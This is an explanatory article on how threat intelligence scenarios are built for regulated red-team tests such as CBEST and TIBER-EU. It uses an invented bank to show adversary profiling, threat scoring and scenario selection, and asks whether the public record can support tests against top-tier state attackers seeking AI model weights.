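# Building threat intelligence scenarios for security tests against top-tier state attackers

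## Threat-led tests, adversary profiles and top-tier state actors

A threat-led test is an authorised attack on an organisation's live systems that follows scenarios drawn from intelligence about real attackers. A specialist firm first studies who might attack the organisation and how those attackers work. Testers then carry out the attack, and nearly everyone in the organisation, including the security staff, is unaware of the exercise. Financial regulators developed the method for banks and for the payment and settlement systems that connect them. Companies that train frontier AI models (the most capable models of their time) could use it too, since they have reason to expect some of the same attackers. But a test can only be as realistic as the intelligence behind it, and the public knows little about how the most capable states run their most important operations. The public record may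 be too thin to support a realistic scenario for an AI developer.

### How a threat-led test differs from a penetration test

An ordinary penetration test looks for technical weaknesses and configuration errors, often in a single system in isolation. The European Central Bank (ECB), whose *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) sets out the European method for threat-led tests, considers ordinary tests useful but says they miss the full course of a targeted attack on a whole organisation, including its people and processes. In a threat-led test, the testers copy the tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) of real groups, which describe how an attacker works, from broad aims down to specific steps. They use these TTPs against the organisation's production systems to test whether the defences hold and whether the defenders notice an intruder and respond well. The test is meant to show the organisation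 where it is weak, and there is no pass or fail.

TIBER-EU and its British counterpart, CBEST, both start from the organisation's critical functions, the services or assets whose compromise would do serious harm. The ECB's companion *TIBER-EU Targeted Threat Intelligence Report Guidance* (2025) gives deposit-taking as an example: if it fails at a large bank, customers cannot make payments, and the shortage of cash can spread through the wider economy. For each system in scope, the organisation sets at least one flag, a concrete objective the testers must reach, such as reading confidential data, altering records or stopping a service. At an AI developer, an obvious critical function would be protecting its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The flag would be to prove that an intruder could copy them out.

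Inside the organisation, only a small control team knows about the test. It manages the test and must be able to stop it at any time, because the targets are live systems that may crash or lose data. An outside firm, the threat intelligence provider, researches the organisation and its likely attackers and writes the scenarios. The red team plans and carries out the attack. TIBER-EU always requires an outside threat intelligence provider and allows an internal red team only in exceptional cases, while CBEST requires accredited independent companies for both roles. A regulator or another public authority oversees the test.

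Real attackers may prepare for months and can ignore the law, while testers have only weeks and must obey it. TIBER-EU narrows the gap with leg-ups, which are access or information that the control team gives the red team, such as an account on the internal network or an explanation of how a target system works. The ECB says a leg-up should not give direct access to the flag or switch off a security control, and the organisation should only share information that an advanced attacker could have obtained with more time and fewer ethical constraints. The control team and the overseeing authority approve each leg-up granted during the test, and the testers record it in their report. Leg-ups let a red team that cannot get through the outer defences test the ones behind them, though the result no longer shows that an attacker would have got in unaided.

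### The schemes and the course of a test

British regulators have used CBEST since 2014, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*. A firm undergoes a test when its regulator requests one as part of routine supervision, when the firm asks for one and the regulator agrees, or when the regulator wants proof of repairs after an incident.

The ECB published TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red teaming) in 2018. National authorities choose whether to adopt it, and those that do can recognise each other's tests, so a cross-border bank need not repeat the exercise in every country. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has since made threat-led penetration testing compulsory for financial firms that the authorities designate. In January 2025 the ECB revised TIBER-EU to include DORA's testing requirements, so one test can satisfy both,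 provided that the firm also meets any formal conditions its authority sets. Tests are normally three years apart. Organisations outside finance can also use TIBER-EU, although the ECB designed it for those with some systemic importance and fairly mature IT. An AI developer could adopt it without changing the framework's basic method.

The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* divides a test into four phases:

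- **Initiation, about 6 weeks.** The firm forms its control team, agrees the scope with the regulator and hires the two outside companies.
- **Threat intelligence, about 10 weeks.** The threat intelligence provider profiles likely attackers, gathers what they could learn about the firm and writes the scenarios, from which a draft test plan follows.
- **Penetration testing, about 14 weeks.** The red team plans and executes the scenarios, then assesses how well the firm detected and responded to them.
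- **Closure, about 4 weeks.** The firm settles its plan for repairs, and the regulator debriefs the outside companies.

These figures add up to 34 weeks, or roughly eight months, but the regulators say the average project takes 9 to 12 months. Slow procurement may explain part of the difference, since the Bank lists it among the factors that affect the timetable. The Bank also tells firms not to treat the weeks as a fixed plan, and to test for longer if the scope requires it. TIBER-EU requires at least 12 weeks for the attack itself, after an indicative four to six weeks of intelligence work.

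### Adversary profiles and the intelligence behind them

An adversary profile is an evidence-based description of an attacker's motive, capability and methods. The threat intelligence provider combines it with target intelligence, which is information an attacker could discover about the organisation, such as leaked passwords, exposed software and employees' social media posts. The provider uses both to write a threat scenario, a fictional end-to-end attack by a profiled adversary on a critical function. A TIBER-EU test uses at least three scenarios. At most one of them, which the ECB calls scenario X, may be based on foresight rather than observed attacks.

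The ECB divides the intelligence used in this work into three types. Strategic intelligence covers who would attack and why, that is, the context that shapes an adversary's situation and intended course of action. Operational intelligence covers when, where and how an adversary would attack, and comes from studying its past campaigns for characteristic patterns. Tactical intelligence covers what happens in a single attack and how, down to the tools the intruders use inside the victim's network.

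The ECB's guidance invents a state group, "APTxx", that can illustrate strategic, operational and tactical intelligence. (APT stands for advanced persistent threat, the industry's term for a well-resourced attacker that stays in a network for a long time.) The strategic intelligence is that APTxx works for country X, that X's relations with Europe have worsened, and that X wants a way to shut down European payment institutions if relations worsen further. One piece of operational intelligence is that the group's disruptive attacks stayed outside finance until one disabled a neighbouring country's central payment processor for two weeks. For tactical intelligence, the ECB's sample table links the group's aim of stealing data to specific malware, such as USBStealer, which carries files out on removable drives. The table follows MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of observed attacker techniques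 that threat intelligence providers and red teams use as a common vocabulary.

Anyone who follows international politics can attempt a strategic assessment of an attacker, but tactical intelligence usually depends on somebody finding the attacker's tools on a compromised machine. A profile of an attacker whom victims seldom catch will therefore tend to cover its motives better than the methods a red team needs to know.

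The ECB allows a profile to describe either a particular group or a generic class of attacker, but it also wants the provider to base its assessment of who is relevant on specific actors. The difference hardly matters for a bank with many known attackers, but it matters a good deal for an organisation whose most dangerous attacker may have no public case history.

### What counts as a top-tier state actor

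"State actor" is too broad a label for a profile, because states run both cheap opportunistic intrusions and operations that take years. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, proposed a finer scale of five operational capacity (OC) levels, which differ in the people, time, money and infrastructure behind an attack.

| Level | RAND's title | People and time | Budget for the operation | Starting position |
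|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access to the target |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure, no access; or an insider with fewer resources but real access |
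| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several relevant professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built up over decades |

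The figures are approximate upper limits for each level. An OC5 operation has ten times the staff and a hundred times the budget of an OC4 operation, and both levels include specialists in human intelligence gathering and physical operations as well as hacking. The budgets cover only a single operation. A state that already has the tools and access pays much less for its next attack than a newcomer would, so the dollar figures understate the resources behind an OC5 operation.

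RAND grades operations rather than organisations, so one intelligence service can operate at more than one level. RAND estimates that the most cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful they rank highest. "Top-tier state actor" here means an attacker at OC5, which is one of the most capable states running an operation as a priority. Working for a major power is therefore not enough to put a hacking group in the top tier, and its routine campaigns are evidence of OC4 operations at most.

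A threat-led test involves far less labour than this. TIBER-EU requires an internal red team to have a lead and at least two more members. Three people working for the 12-week minimum provide 36 person-weeks, compared with about 5,200 at the upper edge of OC4 and over 100,000 at OC5, taking "years" to mean just two. Outside red teams may well be larger, but no plausible team would come close to those figures. Leg-ups can stand in for the result of that effort, for instance by placing the red team where a secret technique would have put a real intruder, but they cannot show whether the defenders would have noticed the technique.

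RAND set its levels in consultation with experts and describes them as thresholds along a continuum, so the round numbers are estimates of scale. The supporting evidence is indirect. RAND cites press reporting that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and an FBI director's remark implying that China had more than 175,000 hackers. These figures make large state programmes credible, but they do not measure the cost of a single top-priority operation.

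*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the scale unchanged and applies it to the theft of the techniques and know-how behind AI models. The team had first asked specialists from its 2025 workshop to assess the adversary levels, which was a modest check on the definitions. The check was not independent, because RAND published both reports and Sella Nevo and Henry Alexander Bradley worked on both.

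### Why model weights might attract such an attacker

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the result of its expensive training. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimates that running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief would also need the model's architecture, but might be able to infer it from the weights, and could then run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, Jason Clinton, nine months into his job as security chief at the AI developer Anthropic, said he spent almost half his time thinking about protecting "that one file". A state might also want the weights to catch up with a rival. According to The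 Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece written after the Chinese company DeepSeek's success, experts put Chinese AI only 7 to 10 months behind American AI. A theft could close that gap overnight, but the stolen model would soon be out of date, and its weights alone would not show the thief how to build the next one. An OC5 operation would be easiest to justify for a model whose capabilities themselves mattered to national security, and RAND wrote its report with the prospect of such models in mind.

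## How an adversary profile becomes an attack scenario

Adversary profiles become scenarios during the threat intelligence phase, and CBEST and TIBER-EU have both published the procedure. Aldmoor, an invented British bank, has a subsidiary in an EU country. British regulators have asked it for a CBEST test, and the authority in the subsidiary's country wants a TIBER-EU test. Both tests cover the same three critical functions: payments, deposit accounts and handling customer records.

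### From scope to handover under CBEST

The work starts with a scope document. The regulator names the critical functions, and the control team proposes the systems that support each one, with an impact assessment and a reason for every choice. The two sides then agree whether the red team should try to read or alter each system's data or stop the service. A senior executive who sponsors the test signs the document. At Aldmoor, the red team will try to stop the payment hub, alter balances in the account ledger and copy the customer database. Nobody has named an attacker yet, so an AI developer could write this document, with its model weights at the top, even if it knew nothing about the states that might want them.

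The control team sends the scope document to the red team and the threat intelligence provider, and gives the provider further information about the firm. The Bank of England's list includes the firm's structure and IT suppliers, a business and technical overview of each system in scope, the firm's current threat assessment, its web domains and internet addresses, and its recent incidents. The Bank also suggests sharing internal project names, which the provider can use to look for breaches the firm has missed. A real attacker would have to discover most of this alone. The Bank wants the provider to have this help partly because the systems behind a critical function leave few traces on the public internet. The provider then writes an intelligence plan, which is mainly a schedule of drafts, reviews and handover dates.

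The provider then writes two reports. The first, the Targeting Report, describes Aldmoor as an attacker would see it. An intruder who wants the payment hub usually needs a foothold elsewhere in the bank first, so the provider starts with the whole organisation and narrows down to the systems in scope, recording weak points in people, processes and infrastructure. It avoids contact with the bank's systems where possible, because the security staff might notice. If it finds a serious weakness, such as an exposed server with a known flaw, it must tell the control team at once, and Aldmoor is free to fix it. The red team can later simulate the flaw, so the repair need not remove that route from the test.

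The second, the Threat Intelligence Report, summarises the main threats, profiles those with the highest scores and sets out the scenarios. Each scenario describes the attacker and its intent, the objective and target, the TTPs, and the stages of the attack in a standard vocabulary such as MITRE ATT&CK. It must target one or more of the systems in scope and should use what the provider found while writing the Targeting Report. The provider must also consider malicious insiders and compromised suppliers in every test, whether they act for themselves or for a sponsor. This matters for state attackers because they can recruit people as well as break into computers.

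Some of the attacks in the report are not tested. The Bank gives physical attacks and attempts to overwhelm a service with traffic as examples. For a destructive attack, the control team may let the red team get as far as a position from which it could do the damage, but no further.

The value of this work depends on the provider's sources. The Bank of England's *Understanding Cyber Threat Intelligence Operations* (2016), written early in the scheme, described providers passing on intelligence "augmented by Government sources". It also rated commercial threat intelligence as relatively immature compared with government intelligence and warned that quality varied considerably between vendors. That judgement is a decade old, but it explains why the Bank accredits providers and asks them to show their evidence.

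Both reports go through at least two drafts. The control team passes the first drafts to the red team, and all three parties discuss them in a workshop. The regulator may then ask for another meeting, and must have at least a week with the drafts before the validation workshop. Meanwhile, the red team turns the scenarios into a draft test plan. It can merge steps that scenarios share, so two attacks on Aldmoor might begin with the same deceptive email and diverge once the red team is inside. But every step in the plan must be traceable to a scenario and to a system in the scope document.

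The Bank of England sets aside three hours for the validation workshop, which the regulator runs. The provider presents its two reports and the regulators comment on them. The red team then presents its draft plan, including start and stop dates, measures to limit the risks and procedures for raising the alarm if something goes wrong. Three hours and a week's reading are enough to check that the chain from function to attacker to test step is complete, but probably not to re-examine the intelligence itself, such as whether a particular state was behind a particular intrusion.

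The provider revises the reports after the workshop. The control team accepts them on the firm's behalf, and the executive sponsor is accountable for them. They are not final until they incorporate the regulator's comments. Their delivery is the formal handover to the red team. The provider stays available during the attack and adds new intelligence as it appears.

### Ranking attackers under TIBER-EU

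The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which contains the detailed rules for threat-led tests under DORA, follows TIBER-EU's method. In some countries the provider can start from a national threat landscape report, in which the authorities describe the geopolitical and criminal threats to the country's financial sector. The ECB says the provider should build on such a report where one exists, while the European Commission's *Article 10 Testing phase* (2025), part of the same regulation, only permits this. Where there is no such report, the provider describes the general threats itself. A provider working for an AI developer would normally have to do this, because the national reports are about finance.

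The bank contributes its own background information. The ECB's list includes the kinds of client that might interest foreign intelligence agencies, specialised research or intellectual property, possible mergers, and geopolitical issues that affect the bank. An AI developer could use almost the same list, although research would move from a minor item to the main one.

The provider first explains why an attacker would care about the critical functions and flags, and how it might reach them. Aldmoor's scope document may say only that the red team should try to stop the payment hub. The provider might add that the subsidiary pays the salaries of most public employees in its country, so an outage would cause political alarm, and that two engineers have described the hub's software in their online profiles. The flags are still provisional. The provider and the bank check them again once they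 have chosen the scenarios, and the red team's plan or the attack itself may lead to further changes.

Next the provider decides who the attackers are. It can begin with broad categories, such as criminals, states and activists, and ask how each relates to the bank. It then ranks the most relevant actors by their intent and capability to attack the bank or one of its functions. The ECB insists on evidence and explicit reasoning for every claim about motive. It also asks the provider to explain why it left out other actors or whole categories.

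Suppose Aldmoor's provider settles on three attackers. Brine and Tallow are invented crime groups, one of which lives by extortion and the other by fraud. The third is APTxx, the state group from the ECB's own guidance, which works for country X. A table in the ECB's format would then look like this:

| Attacker | Payments | Deposit accounts | Customer records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brine (crime group) | Extortion: stop the payment hub until the bank pays | No motive found | Extortion: steal records and threaten to publish them |
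| Tallow (crime group) | Theft: send fraudulent transfers | Theft: inflate balances and withdraw the money | Theft: take identities for use in later frauds |
| APTxx (state group) | Coercion: hold access in reserve and stop payments in a crisis | No motive found | Espionage: monitor X's exiled opponents |

The provider leaves out activists, on the grounds that their attacks on banks have so far gone no further than blocking public websites.

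In the ECB's sample table, the payments cell for APTxx is empty, even though in the sample analysis on the previous page, country X has ordered the group to find a way into European payment institutions. This is probably an oversight, but it shows why the table is useful, since a reviewer can quickly see where a stated motive has no matching threat.

The provider then works out how each attacker would proceed and maps its methods to MITRE ATT&CK. In that catalogue, a tactic is what the attacker wants to achieve at one stage of the attack, a technique is a general way of achieving it, and a procedure is the specific way in which somebody has carried it out. One row for Aldmoor might read:

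| Attacker | Flag | Tactic | Technique | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APTxx | Copy the records of X's exiled opponents | Exfiltration: get data out of the network | Automated exfiltration: scripts send the data out once the attacker has collected them | Malware on a file server gathers records overnight and sends them to a remote machine, as in two earlier intrusions at insurers |

An analyst can fill the first four cells by reasoning alone, because anyone who wants the records has to get them out of the network, and the catalogue lists the ways of doing that. The fifth cell needs a recorded case. The ECB's own row fills it with the behaviour of real malware, though APTxx is invented. A provider short of evidence about a real group could similarly borrow procedures from another group's attacks. The row would look just as complete, and a reader could not tell whether the last cell described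 the named attacker or a different one.

The red team doesn't have to follow the row exactly. The ECB wants it to be ready to switch to other TTPs during the attack. This makes a thin profile less of an obstacle to running the test, but the red team will substitute methods it happens to know.

### How providers score threats

Which attackers get a scenario depends on their scores, but the main documents do not explain how to calculate those scores. The Bank of England's CBEST guide asks for detailed profiles of the "highest-scored threats" and refers providers to a separate specification for the contents of the report. The European Commission's *Annex III Content of the targeted threat intelligence report* (2025) requires at least three scenarios for the profiles with the "highest threat severity scores", but does not give a method either. The ECB's guidance adds only the ranking by intent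 and capability, so the provider in an EU test chooses how to score.

The Bank of England's *STAR-FS Threat Intelligence Report Specification* (2024) contains a method for rating attackers. STAR-FS is a related British scheme of threat-led tests that financial firms commission. The provider scores each attacker's capability and activity separately, and derives the overall severity from the two scores.

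The provider gives the attacker a single capability score of high, medium or low, based on its resources, its skills, its resolve (how much harm it can suffer and still carry on), its access to the target, and how much risk it will accept. The activity rating depends on the date of the attacker's last known incident. The Bank suggests "very active" for an incident within the past 30 days, "newly active" for 30 to 60 days, "inactive" for anything older, and "no activity" if there are no incidents. It doesn't say how to weigh the five parts of capability, or how to combine capability and activity into a severity score.

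The choice of formula matters a lot. Suppose Aldmoor's provider scores high, medium and low capability as 3, 2 and 1, and the four grades of activity as 3, 2, 1 and 0. Brine last struck 12 days ago, Tallow 45 days ago, and APTxx's last known attack was five months ago. The fourth row represents a state intelligence service with excellent hackers and no public case history.

| Attacker | Capability | Activity | Sum | Product | Sum with capability doubled |
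|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brine | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Tallow | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| APTxx | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Unseen state service | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 |

Adding the scores ranks the unseen service last, and multiplying them removes it from the ranking. If the provider doubles the weight of capability, the unseen service ties with Tallow, and APTxx ties with Brine for first place. The specification allows all three formulas.

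The Bank offers its time bands as examples, so a provider could use years instead of days. That would help with APTxx but not with the unseen service, because "no activity" gets the same score whether an attacker has done nothing or has gone unnoticed. The date of the last incident is a sensible guide to the present danger from criminals, who attack often and whose victims usually find out, but for a state operation designed to stay hidden for years, it mostly measures how well the attacker hides.

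The provider can include the unseen service in two ways. Under STAR-FS, it can also write scenarios for attackers who meet "other selection criteria" based on the firm's requirements, so the firm could ask for that service. Or it can rank attackers by intent and capability, as the ECB advises, because a state may have an obvious motive but no known incidents. But other people can check the date of an attack much more easily than a judgement about what a government wants.

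The Bank of England also tells providers to grade the intelligence behind each profile, and suggests a British system called "5x5x5" after its three five-point scales. A letter from A (always reliable) to E (untested) grades the source. A number from 1 to 5 grades the information, where 1 means known to be true without reservation, 3 means the source doesn't know it first-hand but others corroborate it, 4 means nobody can judge it, and 5 means probably false or malicious. A second number sets who may see it. If a mostly reliable security company reports an intrusion by APTxx and others confirm it, the provider could grade that B3. An anonymous claim that APTxx has recruited one of Aldmoor's administrators would be E4.

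The severity score does not take the information's grade into account. An attacker can therefore get a high score based on E4 information, and a reader who sees only the ranking will not know. A high score with a poor grade is likely for the most capable states, because hardly anybody doubts that they have skilled hackers, while claims about how those hackers work may be impossible to judge.

### Choosing the scenarios

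The provider in a TIBER-EU test now drafts a longlist of scenarios, normally six or more. The European Commission requires the proposals to differ in their attackers and TTPs and to cover every critical function in scope. They can be brief at this point. For Aldmoor, the longlist might be:

| | Attacker | Scenario | What the bank loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brine | Stop the payment hub and demand a ransom | Availability |
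| 2 | APTxx | Keep hidden access to the payment hub, ready to stop it in a crisis | Availability |
| 3 | Tallow | Send fraudulent transfers | Integrity |
| 4 | Tallow | Inflate account balances and withdraw the money | Integrity |
| 5 | Brine | Steal customer records and threaten to publish them | Confidentiality |
| 6 | APTxx | Copy the records of X's exiled opponents | Confidentiality |

The control team, the provider, the red team and the test manager (the overseeing authority's official for the test) discuss the longlist in a selection meeting. The head of the control team then chooses at least three scenarios for the red team to carry out. Together, these must include a loss of availability, data integrity and confidentiality.

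The Commission lists four things for the head of the control team to take into account: the provider's recommendation and how firmly each scenario rests on threat intelligence; the test manager's input; the red team's judgement of whether it can carry the scenario out; and the size, complexity and risk profile of the organisation. The ECB's framework adds strategic considerations, such as which scenarios earlier tests used and whether the red team would need leg-ups. Its guidance also mentions the attackers' sophistication, a mixture of motives, the organisation's learning goals, and how much noise a scenario will make. A noisy attack may put the defenders on alert, so it makes sense to run it after the quiet ones.

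Aldmoor's choice might be scenarios 1, 4 and 6, which cover all three functions, all three attackers and all three kinds of loss. Scenario 2 is closest to what the ECB's sample analysis suggests APTxx is planning. But the attack phase may last only 12 weeks, so the red team might say it cannot test whether the bank would notice an intruder who stays hidden for a year. The bank could keep the scenario and shorten it with a leg-up, for example by giving the red team an account near the hub. That would test the last steps of the attack but not the long concealment. Judging scenarios by feasibility is reasonable, since the bank learns nothing from a scenario that nobody can run, but it counts against the slow, expensive operations that distinguish the most capable states.

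An employee of the tested bank chooses the attacks. As a safeguard, the provider must submit its finished report, with the chosen scenarios, to the test manager. The European Commission allows the authority to approve the report only if it is complete and will make for an effective test. Under CBEST, the firm accepts the reports itself, but only after the regulator has agreed the scenarios at the validation workshop. The Bank of England also requires the outside companies to tell the regulator if they suspect the firm of manipulating the process to get a better result, for example by keeping a vulnerable system out of scope.

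The provider then develops the chosen scenarios. TIBER-EU requires a narrative and a full attack path with references to MITRE ATT&CK. In STAR-FS, the Bank of England prescribes a narrative structure taken from Gustav Freytag's 1863 book on the technique of drama: exposition, rising action, climax, falling action and dénouement. For scenario 6, the exposition is that relations between X and Europe have worsened and that several prominent exiles bank with Aldmoor. In the rising action, APTxx identifies the bank's database administrators on social media and finds a supplier's leaked password. In the climax, the group logs in through the supplier, installs a backdoor and moves towards the customer database. In the falling action, it steals the records. In the dénouement, X uses the exiles' addresses and payments to pressure them, while APTxx keeps its access for later.

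The Bank says presenting the scenario as a story makes it easier to separate the fixed information from the places where the red team may improvise. It also gives the bank a way to report the results, since the red team can show how far into the story it got.

### Probable attacks and forecasts

The Bank of England tells providers to concentrate on what is "probable rather than theoretically possible". The ECB says that scenarios should not rest on historical data alone, and gives providers creative freedom to forecast attacks. Read on their own, these instructions seem to conflict, because the first appears to prefer attacks that have happened before.

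The gap is smaller in the other documents. The ECB's framework also prefers the "realistic" to the "theoretically possible", and the European Commission refers to "probable threat scenarios". The Bank of England describes prediction as a key aspect of the STAR-FS report, as long as the provider bases it on an understanding of the current situation. The EU institutions and the Bank of England both want forecasts that start from evidence, but they differ in how far the provider may go beyond it.

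The ECB wants the provider to consider where an attacker will go next and which new avenues it will explore. The provider should take account of how sophisticated the attacker's techniques are, how quickly it adapts, whether it heads straight for its goal or spreads through the network first, and how well it knows the financial sector. These are easiest to judge from past behaviour. APTxx has already disabled a payment processor in a neighbouring country and has used both physical and digital means elsewhere in Europe. The provider could therefore forecast that it will attack Aldmoor's payment hub by sending a false technician into a data centre and combining the visit with a stolen password. This exact attack has never happened, but each part has a precedent, so the provider can reasonably offer it as an ordinary threat-led scenario. An attack that depended on a technique nobody had seen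 before would have to be the test's one scenario X.

CBEST scenarios are fictional stories built on real attacks, so in principle they could also include the false technician. The red team might have to leave out the visit itself, since physical attacks can fall outside a CBEST test. But the CBEST guide has no equivalent of scenario X. A provider that wanted to include an unprecedented technique would have to persuade the regulator that it was probable, or suggest that the firm explore it outside the test.

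The Bank makes some allowance for thin evidence. It accepts that a provider may find no intelligence about a threat to a particular critical function but may find evidence of a more general threat that applies to it. It requires scenarios to draw on real attacks but does not say that the profiled attacker must have carried them out. A provider could therefore base a scenario about a little-known intelligence service on the recorded methods of other services, if it could argue that they probably work alike.

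It is harder to judge which attacks are "probable" for a state service than for a criminal gang. A state may be very likely to attack a certain bank or AI developer, while each of the dozens of methods it might use is unlikely on its own. A provider who asks which method is most probable will tend to choose the one with the most recorded cases, and for a state service those cases come mainly from detected operations.

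The Bank of England's *An Introduction to Cyber Threat Modelling*, which the STAR-FS specification quotes at length, gives an example of reasoning from motive to method. In the example, a foreign state's intelligence services want to be able to disrupt a British bank's high-frequency trading in a future crisis, but would prefer to threaten the disruption and never carry it out. The Bank concludes that they will want several hidden points of access and will try to maintain them over time, and that they may approach the legal staff attached to the trading business rather than the general help desk.

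The first inference is sound, since a threat held in reserve is useless if the bank can remove it by closing one way in. The second is one possibility among many, and the Bank presents it that way. A red team can infer from motive that it should be patient and quiet and prepare more than one way in, but not which tools to use. Whether the defenders notice an intruder often depends on those tools.

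### Named groups and generic classes

An attacker with no case history may not have a name. The ECB's guidance, which combines the minimum requirements under DORA with advice from earlier tests, permits profiles of a generic class of attacker. This permission is part of the requirements and also appears in the European Commission's regulation. The ECB prefers specific actors, but words this as something the provider "should" do. A report that profiles a generic class can therefore meet the legal minimum, though the authority could still withhold approval if it thought the report too vague for an effective test.

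The two statements also apply to different stages of the work, and a provider can often satisfy both. Suppose Aldmoor's provider finds five extortion gangs that have attacked similar banks in the past year, all using malware hired from the same criminal supplier. It can name the five in its assessment and then write one profile of the class. That profile summarises only what known groups have done, and the red team loses little by not knowing which gang it is playing.

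If investigators have not publicly tied any operation to a top-tier state actor, a class profile of such actors has no known members to summarise. The provider would have to fill the profile from the recorded campaigns of state groups in general. Most of those campaigns are routine operations, at OC4 or below. The red team would then rehearse an average state campaign, and Aldmoor's board might read in the results that the bank had held out against "a state attacker".

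Under STAR-FS, the Bank of England lets the provider enter a class of attacker instead of a name, but it still expects the provider to specify the country if the attacker is a state, and to tailor the intelligence to the firm in either case. If a provider profiled country Y's foreign intelligence service without naming a group, it could fill in the motive, intended effect (such as theft of intellectual property), target sectors, resources and skills, mostly from political analysis and general reporting. But the specification also requires the attacker's methods in six stages, from reconnaissance to the exploitation of what it has taken, and a dated list of its known incidents. Those fields would be empty or filled with other attackers' operations. A careful provider would mark the borrowed entries and give them a lower grade.

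The European Commission requires proposed scenarios to differ in their attackers and TTPs, which further limits the use of generic profiles. A provider could propose an unnamed attacker from each of three states, but if it drew their methods from the same pool of public cases, the scenarios would differ only in the state behind the attack. To vary the methods too, it would have to know something about how each state works.

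An EU test therefore gives the provider two ways to cover an intelligence service with a strong motive and no public record. The provider can write a generic-class profile with borrowed methods and present it as an ordinary threat-led scenario, or it can imagine new methods and use the test's only slot for scenario X. CBEST allows the first option if the provider can defend the scenario as probable, and makes no special provision for the second.

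## Why the threat intelligence provider is kept apart from the red team

One group has decided how APTxx would attack Aldmoor, and another will carry out the attack. The British and EU authorities divide the work this way even though a single team could probably do both jobs faster and for less money. Red teams already know a lot about attackers, and the ECB's *TIBER-EU Guidance for Service Provider Procurement* (2025) includes threat intelligence among the skills they should have. Both authorities require the analysts to come from outside the tested firm, and the EU authorities also have explicit rules to keep the analysts independent of the testers.

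### What the rules require

The Bank of England describes the threat intelligence provider and the red team each as "an independent company" that the firm hires, so Aldmoor could not use its own staff for either job under CBEST. It is less clear whether one company could do both, because "independent" could mean independent of the firm or of each other. Elsewhere in its guide, the Bank seems to assume two suppliers, since it tells their project managers to exchange contact details and sets a formal point at which one hands over to the other. But two divisions of the same company could do that too, so a firm that wanted to hire only one company would need to ask the regulator.

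The European Commission's rules define the threat intelligence provider as experts whom the firm hires for each test and who work neither for the firm nor for a company in its group that runs its IT. The red team can come from outside or, if the authority approves, from the firm's own staff. One outside company can supply both the intelligence and the attack, but it must use separate staff for each, and the analysts must not report to the testers. The ECB adds that the testers must not unduly influence the threat intelligence report before the handover.

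Members of an internal red team must have worked for the firm, or for an IT company in its group, for the previous 12 months, which probably stops firms from hiring testers for the occasion and calling them internal. The firm needs a written policy on the testers' competence and conflicts of interest, and the test must not weaken its normal defences. DORA also requires firms to hire outside testers every three tests, and a team that mixes employees with outsiders counts as internal.

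| | CBEST | TIBER-EU and the EU regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Threat intelligence | Outside company | Outside company |
| Red team | Outside company | Outside company, or the firm's own staff if the authority approves |
| One company for both | Unclear | Allowed, with separate staff |
| Proof of competence | Accreditation of the company and exams for key staff | References, CVs, certificates and minimum experience |
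| Main check | The Bank of England accredits companies in advance | The control team checks them for each test, and the authority can block the contract |

Under CBEST, the Bank of England accredits each company, which must also belong to CREST, a membership body for cyber security companies with an enforceable code of conduct. CREST sets one exam for people who lead threat intelligence teams and two for red teams. Of the red team exams, one is for managers and includes the risks to live systems, and the other is for specialists in simulated attacks. Certified staff sign off all the main deliverables, so the person responsible for the intelligence report has passed a different exam from the people responsible for the attack.

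EU rules have no equivalent list of approved companies. The European Commission instead sets minimum levels of experience. A threat intelligence team needs a manager with five years in the field and a colleague with two, with at least three earlier assignments between them. A red team needs a manager with five years' experience, two testers with two years each, and five earlier assignments. The ECB doesn't recommend particular certificates for testers, because certificates appear and disappear in different markets. It suggests asking whether the exam for a certificate included technical tasks or only multiple-choice questions, and warns that the answers to some exams are easy to find online. It also advises control teams to talk to the staff as well as check their certificates.

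Firms that cannot find a qualified supplier can ask for an exception. They must show that none is available and take steps to reduce the extra risk, and the authority can still refuse. The European Commission includes the separation of staff among the requirements that a firm may relax, but not the rule that the threat intelligence provider must come from outside, which is part of the definition of a provider. On a literal reading, a firm could in exceptional circumstances let a single outside team write the scenarios and carry them out, but it could not write the scenarios itself.

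### The reasons regulators give

The ECB says writing the intelligence report requires "an unbiased and independent view" of the firm and its threats. A bank's own staff know its systems better than any outsider, but they have decided which attackers to worry about and built the defences accordingly. If Aldmoor's security team believed that criminals were its only serious enemies, it would write three criminal scenarios, and the test would examine the defences the team had already thought about.

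Outsiders can also have a stake in the bank. The ECB therefore rules out companies whose other work for the bank, past or present, creates a conflict of interest. A company that runs Aldmoor's security monitoring, for example, would be reluctant to write a scenario that its own monitoring would miss. The ECB also strongly recommends changing providers for every test, because a new one brings different research routines and methods.

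CBEST also uses the outsiders' independence to assess the firm. After the attack, the threat intelligence provider assesses the firm's own threat intelligence staff, and the red team assesses how well the firm detects and responds to attacks. For the threat intelligence assessment, the firm scores itself and the provider challenges the scores. The Bank of England does not let firms vet the results before the regulator receives them.

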